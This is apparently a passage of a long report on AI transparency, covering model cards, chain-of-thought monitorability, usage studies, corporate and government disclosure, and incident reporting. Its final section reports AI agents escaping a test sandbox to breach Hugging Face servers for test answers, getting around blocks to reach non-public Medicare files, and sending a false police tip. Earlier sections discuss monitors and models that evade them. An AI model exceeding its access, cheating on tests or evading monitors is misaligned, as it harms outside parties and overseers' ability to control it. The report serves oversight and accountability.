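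Outside testers can make up for some of these gaps if they get access to a model before its release, but Wan and colleagues found that only some companies allow this. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI said they had commissioned outside tests of their latest models, and Z.ai said it had not. OpenAI named seven organisations that had tested GPT-5.5. The institute's experts gave no company higher than a C+ for risk assessment, which covers internal and outside testing.

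Readers often get the company's account of what outside testers found. OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the institute that they have the final say over what goes into their cards. OpenAI added that it shows its summaries to the testers first so they can check the facts. Some testers also publish their own reports.

### Three developers on one risk

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers call this text a chain of thought, and they use automated monitors to read it for signs that a model is about to do something harmful. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish test results on the risk that a model does harm without the monitor noticing. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, audited what the three companies had disclosed by mid-October 2026. They looked for five indicators:

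- Access: qualified outsiders can read the raw reasoning and check relevant facts about the model's design.
- Naturalness: how easily a person can follow the written reasoning.
- Faithfulness: how well the text matches the computation that produced the answer.
- Detection: the share of harmful acts that the monitor misses.
- Uplift: how much better a monitor does when it can read the reasoning than when it sees only the model's actions.

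Each of the three developers gets full marks for disclosure on uplift and partial marks on the other four indicators. The table shows what they publish on the indicators that involve test results. Its last row covers a related measure outside the five, a model's ability to control what its written reasoning reveals.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | Its own measures | Its own measures | A score in line with the 0–4 scale that Davies and Bearman propose |
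| Faithfulness | A score for "unfaithful thinking" in an automated audit of behaviour | Its own tests | Nothing systematic in its safety reports, but separate research |
| Detection | Results on several sets of adversarial tests, including SHADE-Arena and LinuxArena | Overall results for ordinary conditions, and separate scores for adversarial ones | Results on LinuxArena, a version using internal code, and situations that tempt the model to misbehave |
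| Uplift | Monitors with and without the reasoning, on SHADE-Arena | Monitors that see actions, reasoning or everything | Monitors that see actions, reasoning or both |
| Control over reasoning | Mythos 5.1 slightly higher than Mythos Preview, with the best prompt | Astra substantially higher than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 Thinking | Gemini 4 Argon no higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro, allowing for length |

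(SHADE-Arena and LinuxArena test whether a model can carry out a harmful task without a monitor catching it.)

In the last row, each company compared its model's control over its reasoning with that of its own earlier models, so the row does not show that Google's model has the least control and OpenAI's the most. If Astra had risen from 2% to 12% on a common scale and Argon had stayed at 20%, all the statements in the row could still be true, and Argon would have more control than Astra. The companies also used different prompts, and only Google is described as adjusting for the length of the reasoning.

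Uplift is hard to compare too, even though all three companies got full marks for it. If a monitor catches 60 of 100 harmful acts from the actions alone and 90 when it can also read the reasoning, one company could report this as a gain of 30 percentage points, another as a 50% improvement, and a third as a 75% cut in missed acts. Uplift also depends on which acts are tested. If most of them are obvious from the actions, reading the reasoning will add little, however informative it is. Davies and Bearman found that the companies' uplift results differ in tasks, conditions and metrics. Anthropic and Google both use LinuxArena to measure detection, but the industry has no standard configuration for comparing monitors.

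Davies and Bearman conclude that companies could feasibly report all five indicators, because at least one developer has reported on each. This is a little optimistic, since no company made more than a partial disclosure on any indicator except uplift. A full report on faithfulness would need several kinds of test, because the text a model writes can fail to match its reasoning in several ways, and none of the three companies publishes such a set. The audit does show that companies can start reporting on all five. It is already slightly out of date, because Anthropic and OpenAI both released new flagship models in November.

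The companies do disclose bad news about how easily their models can be monitored. OpenAI reported that Astra showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with its earlier models, and Google wrote that Argon was harder to monitor than its predecessors, although its reasoning remained readable. OpenAI's statement led Senator Chris Van Hollen to press the company for a risk assessment. But OpenAI had released the model anyway, and Davies and Bearman infer that pressure on a company's reputation may not be enough to keep models easy to monitor.

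### When the card appears

A model card is most useful when customers are deciding whether to adopt a model, so a late one loses much of its value. In 2025 several large developers published cards late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published a model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its card in August.

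By 2026 the leading companies were usually publishing a card with each major release. Anthropic's card for Fable 5, for example, is dated 9 June, the day of the launch. Companies still decide which releases are major enough for a full report. Google told the Future of Life Institute that it considered Gemini 3 Pro its most recent "new" flagship for the purposes of its safety framework. It published a full framework report for that model, but for Gemini 3.1 Pro it pointed to a less detailed model card. Google's distinction may be reasonable, since a new version number is a poor guide to how much a model has changed, but an outsider would need the test results for both models to check it.

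Publishing everything on release day can also lead companies to rush the tests or the explanation of them, because they rarely delay a launch to give the people writing the card more time. Regular reports can relieve some of this pressure. Davies and Bearman suggest that companies could report their indicators either every quarter or with each new model. It would be sensible to publish the results that bear on the release decision on release day, and to leave slower studies for a later report with a fixed deadline.

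### Models in use without a card

Companies start using their best models before the public hears about them. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that this internal use lasts weeks or months before release, and that Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. If a developer publishes its system card at release, the public has no document on the model during that time. The model may already be writing the company's code or running its experiments, with access to systems that no customer would get.

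The Future of Life Institute asked companies whether outside testers finished their work before or after a model went into broad internal use. OpenAI answered that they finished after. The published table has only one other answer, which was that the tests came before. The institute recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use begins.

OpenAI did explain some of its controls. It told the institute that deploying a model with strong hacking skills is risky even internally, because the model might be able to copy itself out of the company or sabotage research. It runs a monitor across its standard internal coding agents, which are models that work on code with some independence. The monitor reads each agent's full history, including its reasoning, and alerts staff to suspicious actions. The only other company to answer the question about testing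 requirements has formal rules for internal deployment that are less strict than its rules for public release. These answers describe policies and systems in general, but not which unreleased models a company is using now, or for what.

The public can learn a little more when a company gives outsiders access. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). The study required access to unpublished information about internal use at these companies.

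Policy proposals for wider disclosure would mostly have companies report to governments. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in October on a plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, that covers the use of AI to develop new models. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint published in August, explains how such a requirement could work. It would apply to developers that have begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ calculations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. They would file a confidential report every quarter, and another within four business days of discovering a major change. ARI adapted this timetable from the reports that US listed companies file with the securities regulator.

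Each report would give the share of the company's computing power used by AI systems working on their own, in several categories of research, and the share of those systems' output that a person has examined. If the first figure rose from 10% to 40% in a year while the second fell from 20% to 2%, an official would see that the company was handing research over to AI much faster than it was checking the results. Companies could add their own estimates, such as how many hours of human research the AI systems had replaced, but ARI wants the main figures to be ones an auditor can verify.

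Computing power is easier to audit than researchers' impressions, but it can be a misleading measure. An AI system that chooses the design of the next model may use very little computing power, while thousands of routine experiments use a great deal. ARI would therefore also require companies to report on the quality of human oversight, including whether people can step in before the company uses an AI system's work and whether they have too much of that work to assess properly.

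The blueprint treats internal use as a form of deployment, so its safety standards would apply before a model's public release. But it would require companies to publish test results only for models they release. Under these rules, Anthropic could still have used Mythos Preview for six weeks without publishing a card, although the government would have had the power to examine the model. Public summaries of the quarterly reports would cover only safety, evaluation and oversight, which ARI considers less commercially sensitive than the rest. ARI also promises that no company would face a penalty for a truthful disclosure alone. That would reduce, but not remove, companies' incentive to avoid looking for problems, since officials could respond to a disclosure by demanding more reports.

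A company could disclose more to the public without describing its unreleased models in detail. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* notes that transparency sometimes conflicts with security. It recommends that companies publish their policies on when to build larger models, when to disclose dangerous abilities and how to control internal use. A published policy doesn't show whether the company follows it, but employees and outside assessors can compare it with what they see.

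### What companies can safely publish

Companies have good reason to keep dangerous technical detail, descriptions of their defences, raw reasoning and some test questions out of a public card. Davies and Bearman accept that raw reasoning can contain dangerous information that the model leaves out of its answer, and that other developers could use the reasoning to train their own models. Published test questions may end up in the training data for later models, which would spoil the test.

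These reasons justify withholding much less than companies usually leave out. For the hacking test, a developer could divide the information like this:

| Part of the test | Publish | Share only in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Number, type and difficulty, with an old example | The tasks still in use |
| Effort | Attempts per task, tools, staff time, and whether the model could refuse | The instructions that worked best |
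| Result | Success rate, range of uncertainty, overlap with training data | Any working attack |
| Safeguards | Share of attacks that got through, and differences from the version customers use | How those attacks got through |
| Decision | The threshold, when the company set it, and who approved the release | Security details behind the decision |

The middle column would show an attacker roughly how capable the model is, but a determined one could find that out by using the model. Readers would also learn whether a score of 0% came from 20 attempts or 300.

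Companies can also object that a law naming a particular test would force them to keep running it after it became too easy. Developers might train their models to do well on the required test without making them safer. Davies and Bearman consulted about ten researchers, some at frontier developers. The most substantive advice they received was not to prescribe particular methods, so they specify what information a company should report and let the company choose the test.

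That protects companies from a bad template but does little to make their disclosures comparable. All three developers already disclose uplift fully by this standard, and their results still can't be compared. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found a similar problem in a proposed federal framework for frontier AI, whose requirement for comparable transparency reports depends on unstated prerequisites. Agreed definitions are presumably among them.

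Companies could report results from their own best test alongside those from one shared test with fixed tasks, tools and numbers of attempts. An outside body would replace the shared test when it became too easy. For one round of releases, companies would run both the old and new shared tests, so that readers could separate changes in scores due to the models from those due to the test.

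## Disclosure about AI in use

After a developer releases a model, several companies each hold part of the evidence about how it affects people. Few publish their part, and hardly anyone combines the evidence.

### Who can see what

A developer that hosts its own model, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, can see what people type and what the model answers, but usually not what happens next. If a hospital's letter-drafting program gives a patient the wrong date for an operation, the developer's logs contain a fluent letter and perhaps a thank-you from the clerk. The hospital learns of the mistake when the patient doesn't arrive, but it sees only its own letters, so it can't tell whether the software firm's other customers are affected too. Many business customers also require contracts that limit how long the developer keeps their data and what it may do with it.

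A developer that offers its model for download may not see users' conversations with the model or the effects of its use. It can count downloads, but a single download may serve one hobbyist or a chatbot with a million users. Deployers also miss some AI use within their own organizations, because staff use chatbots on personal accounts without telling anyone and suppliers add AI features to software that the company bought years ago.

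### How developers study conversations

Anthropic studies usage with a tool that it first named Clio and now calls Anthropic Insights. Willison, in *Clio*, explains the main idea: Claude itself summarises and sorts the conversations, so that private details should be gone before a person sees the results. The process works roughly like this:

1. Claude reads each conversation and writes a short summary without names or other identifying details. If a nurse asks about a particular patient's insulin, the summary might be "the user wants help checking a medicine dose".
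2. Software groups summaries that have similar meanings.
3. The system drops any group that comes from too few people or conversations, since a very small group could identify someone.
4. Claude gives each remaining group a title and description, and arranges the groups under broader headings.
5. A further automated check removes descriptions that still contain private information.
6. Analysts see the titles and the size of each group, but not the nurse's messages.

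Anthropic compares the results to Google Trends, which shows what people search for without showing who searched. The method can find uses that nobody thought to look for. Anthropic tested the method on artificial conversations whose topics it already knew, and reported that the method recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

The third step protects privacy, but it also removes rare events. If analysts can see only groups of at least 1,000 conversations, a harm that occurs in 200 of every million conversations won't show up in their results from a sample of a million. Across a billion conversations, the same harm would occur 200,000 times. A developer can search for a known harm directly, but only if somebody decides to look for it.

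### Two studies of scientists

In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each published a study of how scientists use their products. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers about 207,000 research sessions. The largest use reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) was data analysis, at 33.7% of Claude sessions and 48.1% of sessions in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Anthropic estimated that data analysis takes up 27.6% of researchers' working time, somewhat less than its share of Claude sessions.

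OpenAI's study in *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) covers more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a special ChatGPT plan. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. The scientists followed up on the AI's output after about a third of their requests, and more often when the task needed more expertise.

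The two studies can't establish that scientists analyse data with Claude and write papers with ChatGPT, because they measure use differently. Anthropic counted sessions, while Liao and colleagues calculated each scientist's mix of messages and then averaged across scientists. These methods can give very different results. If one scientist sends 900 messages about code and nine others each send 100 about reading, half of all the messages concern code, but code makes up only 10% of the average scientist's use. The companies also used their own task categories and studied different groups of people.

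Neither set of logs shows whether the science was any good. A scientist who doesn't follow up may have trusted a wrong answer, or may have checked the answer in the laboratory. Surveys can supply some of the missing information. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, combined 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini with a survey of over 600 scientists, who estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, which would be hard to detect in a chat log. But people are poor judges of their own time savings, and those who answer such surveys may like AI more than their colleagues do. OpenAI reports near the top of its study's page that 98% of the scientists it surveyed, all of whom had signed up for a ChatGPT plan, expect AI to speed up discovery in their field.

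Anthropic has also interviewed its users, using an AI interviewer to talk to people in 159 countries for *What 81,000 people want from AI*. One was an American technical support specialist whose employer had dismissed them to replace them with an AI system. No study of the employer's conversations with that system would have revealed the dismissal. Anthropic heard about it only because this person also used Claude, so interviews with users will miss most people whom AI affects through someone else's decision.

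### Letting outsiders choose the questions

A developer that runs its own usage studies also chooses what to ask. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that published analyses often answer the developer's questions rather than those of outside researchers. Public collections of conversations are the main alternative, but they contain more casual use.

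In spring 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies of Claude usage. *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) names them as a language laboratory at Stanford, a psychology laboratory at Oxford, and METR. Anthropic believes that no AI company had allowed public independent studies of its usage data before. Benzinga (2026) reports that the work covered about 250,000 conversations and that more than half involved people handing over consequential tasks. That result is less comfortable for a developer than one about productive scientists, because it means the model's mistakes often matter.

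The groups were only partly independent. Anthropic selected them, ran the data collection and gave them aggregate results rather than conversations. If its tool had misclassified a trivial request as a consequential one, the researchers would have had trouble noticing. Anthropic has good reason not to give strangers its customers' conversations, but an auditor who signed a confidentiality agreement could check a sample. The company did publish the aggregate data, so others can at least repeat the last stage of the analysis.

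### Threat reports

Usage studies mostly describe ordinary customers. Threat reports are the main public source for cases of misuse, such as fraud, hacking, propaganda or surveillance. OpenAI began publishing such cases in February 2024, and by October 2025 it had reported disrupting more than 40 networks. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft publish similar reports.

A typical case describes who the users seemed to be, what they asked the model to do, how much it helped and what the company did about it. Other companies can then look for the same people on their own services. This works best when the report includes technical details such as web addresses and file signatures. Security researchers criticised Anthropic's November 2025 account of a Chinese state-backed hacking campaign because it included none they could search for on their own networks.

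Companies can publish only the cases they detect, and they choose which of those to publish. Some omissions are sensible, since a report can alert criminals to a police investigation. But because of this selection, readers can infer almost nothing about the amount of misuse from the number of published cases. For example, one developer might have 1,000 criminal groups among its users, catch 100 of them and publish ten cases. Another might have 50, catch 40 and publish 20. Judging by the reports alone, the second appears to have twice as many criminal groups, though it has far fewer and catches most of them.

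Developers could publish more useful figures without naming anyone: the number of accounts they closed for each type of misuse, how they found those accounts, and how often their detection fails in tests. They already publish regular counts mainly for child sexual abuse material, because US law requires online services to report what they find to a national clearing house. OpenAI made 947 such reports in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the first half of 2025. The increase doesn't show how much more common the abuse became, because OpenAI also gained many users in that period and gave them more ways to upload images.

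### More about use, little about harm

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*, by Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya (April 2026), covers what companies publish about the effects of their models. Pratt and Tanjaya reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports from 13 organisations. These included most of the large American developers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Smith, *Report on foundation model impacts released*, 2026). Pratt and Tanjaya divided good disclosure into four practices, made up of 19 processes, and rated how much the leaders in each practice and the other organisations had progressed since the year before.

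| Practice | Progress by leaders | Progress by the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information about usage | Significant | Limited or moderate (the published summary gives both) |
| Supporting and sharing research on effects on society | Moderate | Moderate |
| Reporting incidents and policy violations | Moderate | Limited |
| Sharing user feedback | Moderate | Moderate |

These ratings measure change over a year, so a company that started from nothing could have made significant progress and still disclose less than one that already published a lot and made limited progress. Partnership on AI is also connected to the companies it rates, because Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta and Microsoft were among its founders.

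The public knows more than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. Developers have warned about risks to entry-level workers, for instance, but have published no research on the abuse of workers in their own supply chains. They voluntarily report some security incidents but often overlook broader harm to users, and they ask for feedback about security flaws more than about other safety problems.

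Commercial incentives probably explain much of this pattern. A study showing that scientists rely on a product helps the company sell it, but an estimate of how many people the product has misled helps those people sue the company. Harm is also harder to measure, because the evidence is often outside the conversation. OpenAI came close to an exception in October 2025, when it estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that was about 1.2 million people. The figure gave health services important information about demand for help, but it didn't show whether ChatGPT had made those people safer or put them in greater danger. That would require knowing what happened to them afterwards.

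Pratt and Tanjaya also note that developers are sharing more information in private, and argue that this can't replace public disclosure. A government that learns about an incident in confidence may be able to fix the cause, but a hospital choosing a letter-drafting program still won't know the incident happened.

### What deployers put in their corporate reports

Most deployers have never published anything like a system card, so the most likely place to find out what a bank, retailer or hospital group does with AI is its annual report. In *Disclosure of AI-related impacts, risks, and opportunities*, another Partnership on AI study, Allison-Hope, Beech and Bell examined the formal reports of 25 technology companies and 25 others, mostly very large. They read the latest documents available on 31 July 2025, over 200 in all, including financial filings, sustainability reports and AI policies,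 but not websites or publicity.

| Topic | Technology companies | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of breaking laws on technology | 88% | 80% |
| AI makes the business more efficient | 80% | 80% |
| Bias and fairness | 80% | 48% |
| Effects on the workforce | 44% | 20% |
| Risks and opportunities from customers' use of AI | 44% | 16% |
| Risks and opportunities from suppliers' use of AI | 28% | 12% |
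| Concerns that outsiders had raised | 12% | 8% |

Of the 25 companies outside the technology industry, 20 wrote that AI was making them more efficient and five covered its effects on their workforce. Only three discussed suppliers' use of AI, although a company that buys its AI takes on many risks from its suppliers. The figures also overstate how much the companies disclosed, because Allison-Hope and colleagues included borderline cases and counted a topic as covered if a report contained any relevant language. A phrase such as "risks such as AI" could be enough. Almost none of the disclosures about effects on people contained numbers, and no report repeated the findings of a system card, though some mentioned that such cards existed.

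A deployer can disclose much more if it wants to. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) studies the company as a user of its own product. By August 2026, its interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked, and junior posts made up a smaller share of its technical hiring. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. A customer or regulator could use that last figure, because it shows how little of the output people can check. But Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing how much work its agents do, and few other deployers would gain from publishing the same numbers.

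In July 2026 Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026) set out, in draft, what companies could add to their existing reports. The recommendations have four parts:

- Governance covers who on the board is responsible for AI, what that person knows about it and what information reaches the board.
- Strategy covers how AI affects the company's finances and the people around it, including the share of revenue that comes from high-risk uses such as hiring or policing.
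- Management of impacts, risks and opportunities covers how the company finds problems, and how serious a problem must be before the board or the public hears about it.
- Metrics and targets cover how the company measures whether any of this is working.

A company that answered these questions with figures would give investors far more information than most do now. But the draft is voluntary and tells companies to leave out anything that isn't material. Information is material if leaving it out could reasonably be expected to change a reader's decision. If a hospital group with $5 billion in revenue paid $2 million to patients who received wrong letters, the payment would be 0.04% of its revenue. Investors might reasonably ignore that, even though it would matter to the patients. Partnership on AI recognises both financial and social materiality, but lets each company use whichever definition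 its existing rules require.

### When investors can sue

A company that sells shares to the public faces stricter rules than these. It has to file a registration statement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), with a prospectus that describes the business and its risks. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the registration statement contains a material falsehood or omits a material fact that the law required it to include. Buyers don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, as the insurance broker HUB International (2026) explains. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated carefully, but the company can't.

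A material falsehood in a share prospectus can cost a company far more than California's penalties for a missing training-data summary. On 18 November, Anthropic priced 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of about $81 billion (Anthropic, 2026). If a court found a material falsehood in the prospectus and the shares had fallen to $60 because of it, buyers could claim up to $23 a share, or about $22.5 billion if none of them had sold.

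The threat of such lawsuits affects how companies write about risk. In the October version of its filing, Anthropic told investors that its safeguards against misuse "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", as ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reported. The words "have been" matter legally because in 2023 a federal appeals court let investors sue Facebook for describing the misuse of user data as something that might happen when it already had. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes other unusually frank passages. Anthropic warned that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned may decline because they have become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

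The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing ran to 69,800 words, against 15,600 for Meta's when it first sold shares, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. A long list informs investors and also protects the company, because they can't easily complain about a risk it disclosed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the filing played down the danger, mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating most alignment problems as routine. Anthropic's warnings are extreme compared with other prospectuses, but mild compared with what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said elsewhere. Nolan notes that Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%.

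The SEC does not certify that a prospectus is true, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has passed judgement on its accuracy. Instead, investors enforce accuracy by suing when they lose money, but only some false statements about AI cost them money. The law firm Cooley (2026) counted seven AI-related securities lawsuits in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 14 in the first three quarters of 2025. It attributes the increase to companies' temptation to boast about AI when markets reward it, so these lawsuits are a better check on exaggerated abilities than on hidden harm to the public.

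Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing treats harm to other people only as a possible cost to Anthropic. He found that it mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of human skills. He wants the company to publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", that would say, among other things, who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it. Chakravorti has a stake in the proposal, since he runs a register of AI harms that such a statement could use, but the statement would still address a gap. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' interests against those of the people it affects, but those people can't sue over its prospectus unless they own shares.

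Liability can also lead companies to say less. After a company has sold its shares, most lawsuits over its statements rest on a general anti-fraud rule, which requires proof of intent or recklessness. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) the Supreme Court held that an omission breaks the part of that rule on misleading statements only if it makes something the company did say misleading. A deployer that publishes its chatbot's error rate therefore takes on a risk that a silent competitor avoids. In June the same law firm warned in another note (Cooley, 2026) that new state AI laws add to this risk, because investors can compare what a company tells a safety regulator with what it tells them. That should make companies more consistent, but they could achieve this by being vague with both regulators and investors.

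### Government registers

Governments also deploy AI, and people who dislike how a tax office or border agency uses it can't switch to another one. The United States and the United Kingdom both publish registers of government AI uses.

US federal agencies have had to list their uses of AI since an executive order of December 2020, and Congress put the requirement into law two years later. The lists published in December 2024 covered more than 1,700 uses at 37 agencies, over twice as many as the year before. Agencies marked 227 of these uses as affecting people's rights or safety. The lists leave out the Defense Department's individual uses, the intelligence agencies and national security systems, where mistakes could be among the most serious.

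In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found gaps or errors in 15 of the 20 agency lists of AI systems it examined. Two agencies had listed systems that turned out not to be AI. A system that an agency never listed is much harder to discover than an error like this, because an auditor has to search the agency's contracts and question its staff to find it.

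The United Kingdom asks for more detail about fewer systems. Its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, launched in 2021, calls for a plain summary of each tool and a longer technical record covering its data, risks and the role of human decision-makers. The standard applies to tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact with the public directly. Publication was voluntary at first, and few bodies took part. The government made the standard compulsory for central departments in 2024, but by January 2025 the register had only 33 records. A parliamentary committee criticised the slow progress.

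The US lists include many internal tools that the British standard doesn't cover, so the totals of 1,700 entries and 33 records don't mean that American agencies used AI 50 times as much. No one can work out what share of eligible British systems the 33 records represented, because each department decides whether a tool influences a decision "significantly". An official who regards a risk score as only advice to a caseworker may conclude that it needs no record, even if caseworkers nearly always follow it.

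### New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, applies to software that scores or ranks candidates for jobs and promotions. A private employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor test it for racial and gender bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

The audit's central figure is the impact ratio, which compares the success rates of different groups. If a tool passes 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. American officials have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 relies on publicity and doesn't forbid employers from using a tool that scores lower.

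In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for these disclosures. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The study could not show that any particular employer was breaking the law, even among the roughly 95% for which the students found no audit report.

The law is limited by its definition of a covered tool, which includes only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, the software's score must be the only criterion, count for more than any other criterion, or overrule conclusions that people reached on other grounds. An employer that gives the score 40% of the weight, and an interview and work experience 30% each, has to publish an audit. If it cuts the score to 30% and raises the other two to 35% each, it doesn't, though the score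 may still determine the outcome for many candidates. Each employer decides for itself whether its software is covered and doesn't have to tell anyone that it has made that decision.

An employer with no audit on its website may therefore have no hiring software, have software outside the definition, have misread the definition or be ignoring the law. This means the students' count can't establish the compliance rate. The 18 audits they found among 391 employers would mean 90% compliance if only 20 employers had covered tools, but 9% if 200 did.

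As in Dye's model, the public can't distinguish employers that withhold bad results from those that have no results. Wright and colleagues found that nearly all published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. Most hiring tools may be fair by this measure, but an employer whose audit came out badly could also stop using the tool, reduce the weight of its score or decide that the law had never applied. The public would not see any of these responses. The first would be a success for the law, since it would remove a biased tool.

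Rejected applicants rarely know that software was involved, so they can't do much to enforce the law. The city has relied heavily on complaints but received very few. In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public bodies in New York, reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

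A small change to the law would make an employer's failure to disclose informative. The city could require every employer above a certain size to state each year whether it uses software to score or rank candidates, and to explain why if it considers the software exempt. An employer that filed nothing would then be breaking the law regardless of what software it used, and an inspector could check a "no" against the employer's software contracts. The same requirement would work for government departments, though those with nothing to report would have some extra paperwork.

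## Reporting incidents and the lessons from them

When an AI model does something harmful that nobody asked for, its developer usually holds the logs that explain what happened. Other people can learn from the event only if the developer, or someone else, takes a series of steps:

1. Detect the event.
2. Judge how serious it is, and whether to stop the model.
3. Tell the people or organisations it affected.
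4. Tell the authorities.
5. Publish an account.
6. Correct the account as the investigation turns up more.
7. Give other developers enough detail to check their own systems.

For most AI incidents, the developer decides whether and when to report the incident and share the lessons from it. Several incidents in 2026 showed how voluntary reporting can fail at each step.

### The incidents of 2026

In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, so it ran them without the safeguards it builds into its products. The models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, to look for answers to the test. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the models ran their own code on 41 of the site's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's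 *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces most of the activity to a research model that the company never meant to release. OpenAI attributes the breach to its agents' tendency to keep trying tasks that looked impossible, and to training that may have rewarded similar cheating.

A month earlier, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines ran into blocks on Australian government websites. It got around them and reached non-public files behind a portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health scheme. OpenAI said that its models "took actions we did not intend", ABC News reported in *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

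Anthropic published a report on 9 October about unintended actions that Claude had taken on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The police had marked the tip as spam, but they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times.

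| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Philadelphia police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 10–13 July | 19 June, Australian time | July |
| Developer found it | 19 July; linked to Hugging Face on 20 July | By 12 August | About two months later |
| Developer told those affected | 21 July | 10 September | About two months after the event |
| Publication | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 24 September, by the Australian government | 9 October |

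Fortune reported that by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. The company introduced its framework for tracking and disclosing such cases only in September, so the public probably learned of most of them months after they happened.

### Finding the event and judging it

OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it did not run them on the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke in. Instead, Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it before OpenAI knew its models were responsible.

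OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching old records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), citing documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Australia's own agencies had not noticed it. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes another large search, by Anthropic, for models that had reached the open internet during tests. Such searches are valuable, but they find incidents only after they happen.

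Staff can also see a warning and misjudge it. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, which responders traced to agents using an improvised message board. The staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop. In late May another internal team had seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know about the board or understand its significance. They closed some of the gaps and testing resumed. The agents began their attack on Hugging Face within days. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

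An incident can be serious because of the harm it did or because of what it reveals about the model. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact of the Medicare breach "relatively minor" because the agent had reached aggregated statistics and no individual's medical data, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). He was more worried that the agent had got past the barriers without anyone asking it to. Similarly, a false tip to the police does almost no damage if it ends up in a spam folder, but the model that sent it may do something worse next time. A company that ranks incidents only by damage will give cases like these low priority.

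### Telling the people affected and the authorities

OpenAI told Hugging Face the day after it linked its models to the breach. In the Medicare case, it took at least 29 days after recording the incident to tell Services Australia, which runs the portal. The difference may be partly due to pressure, since Hugging Face had already announced an attack and was investigating it, while nobody in Australia was asking questions.

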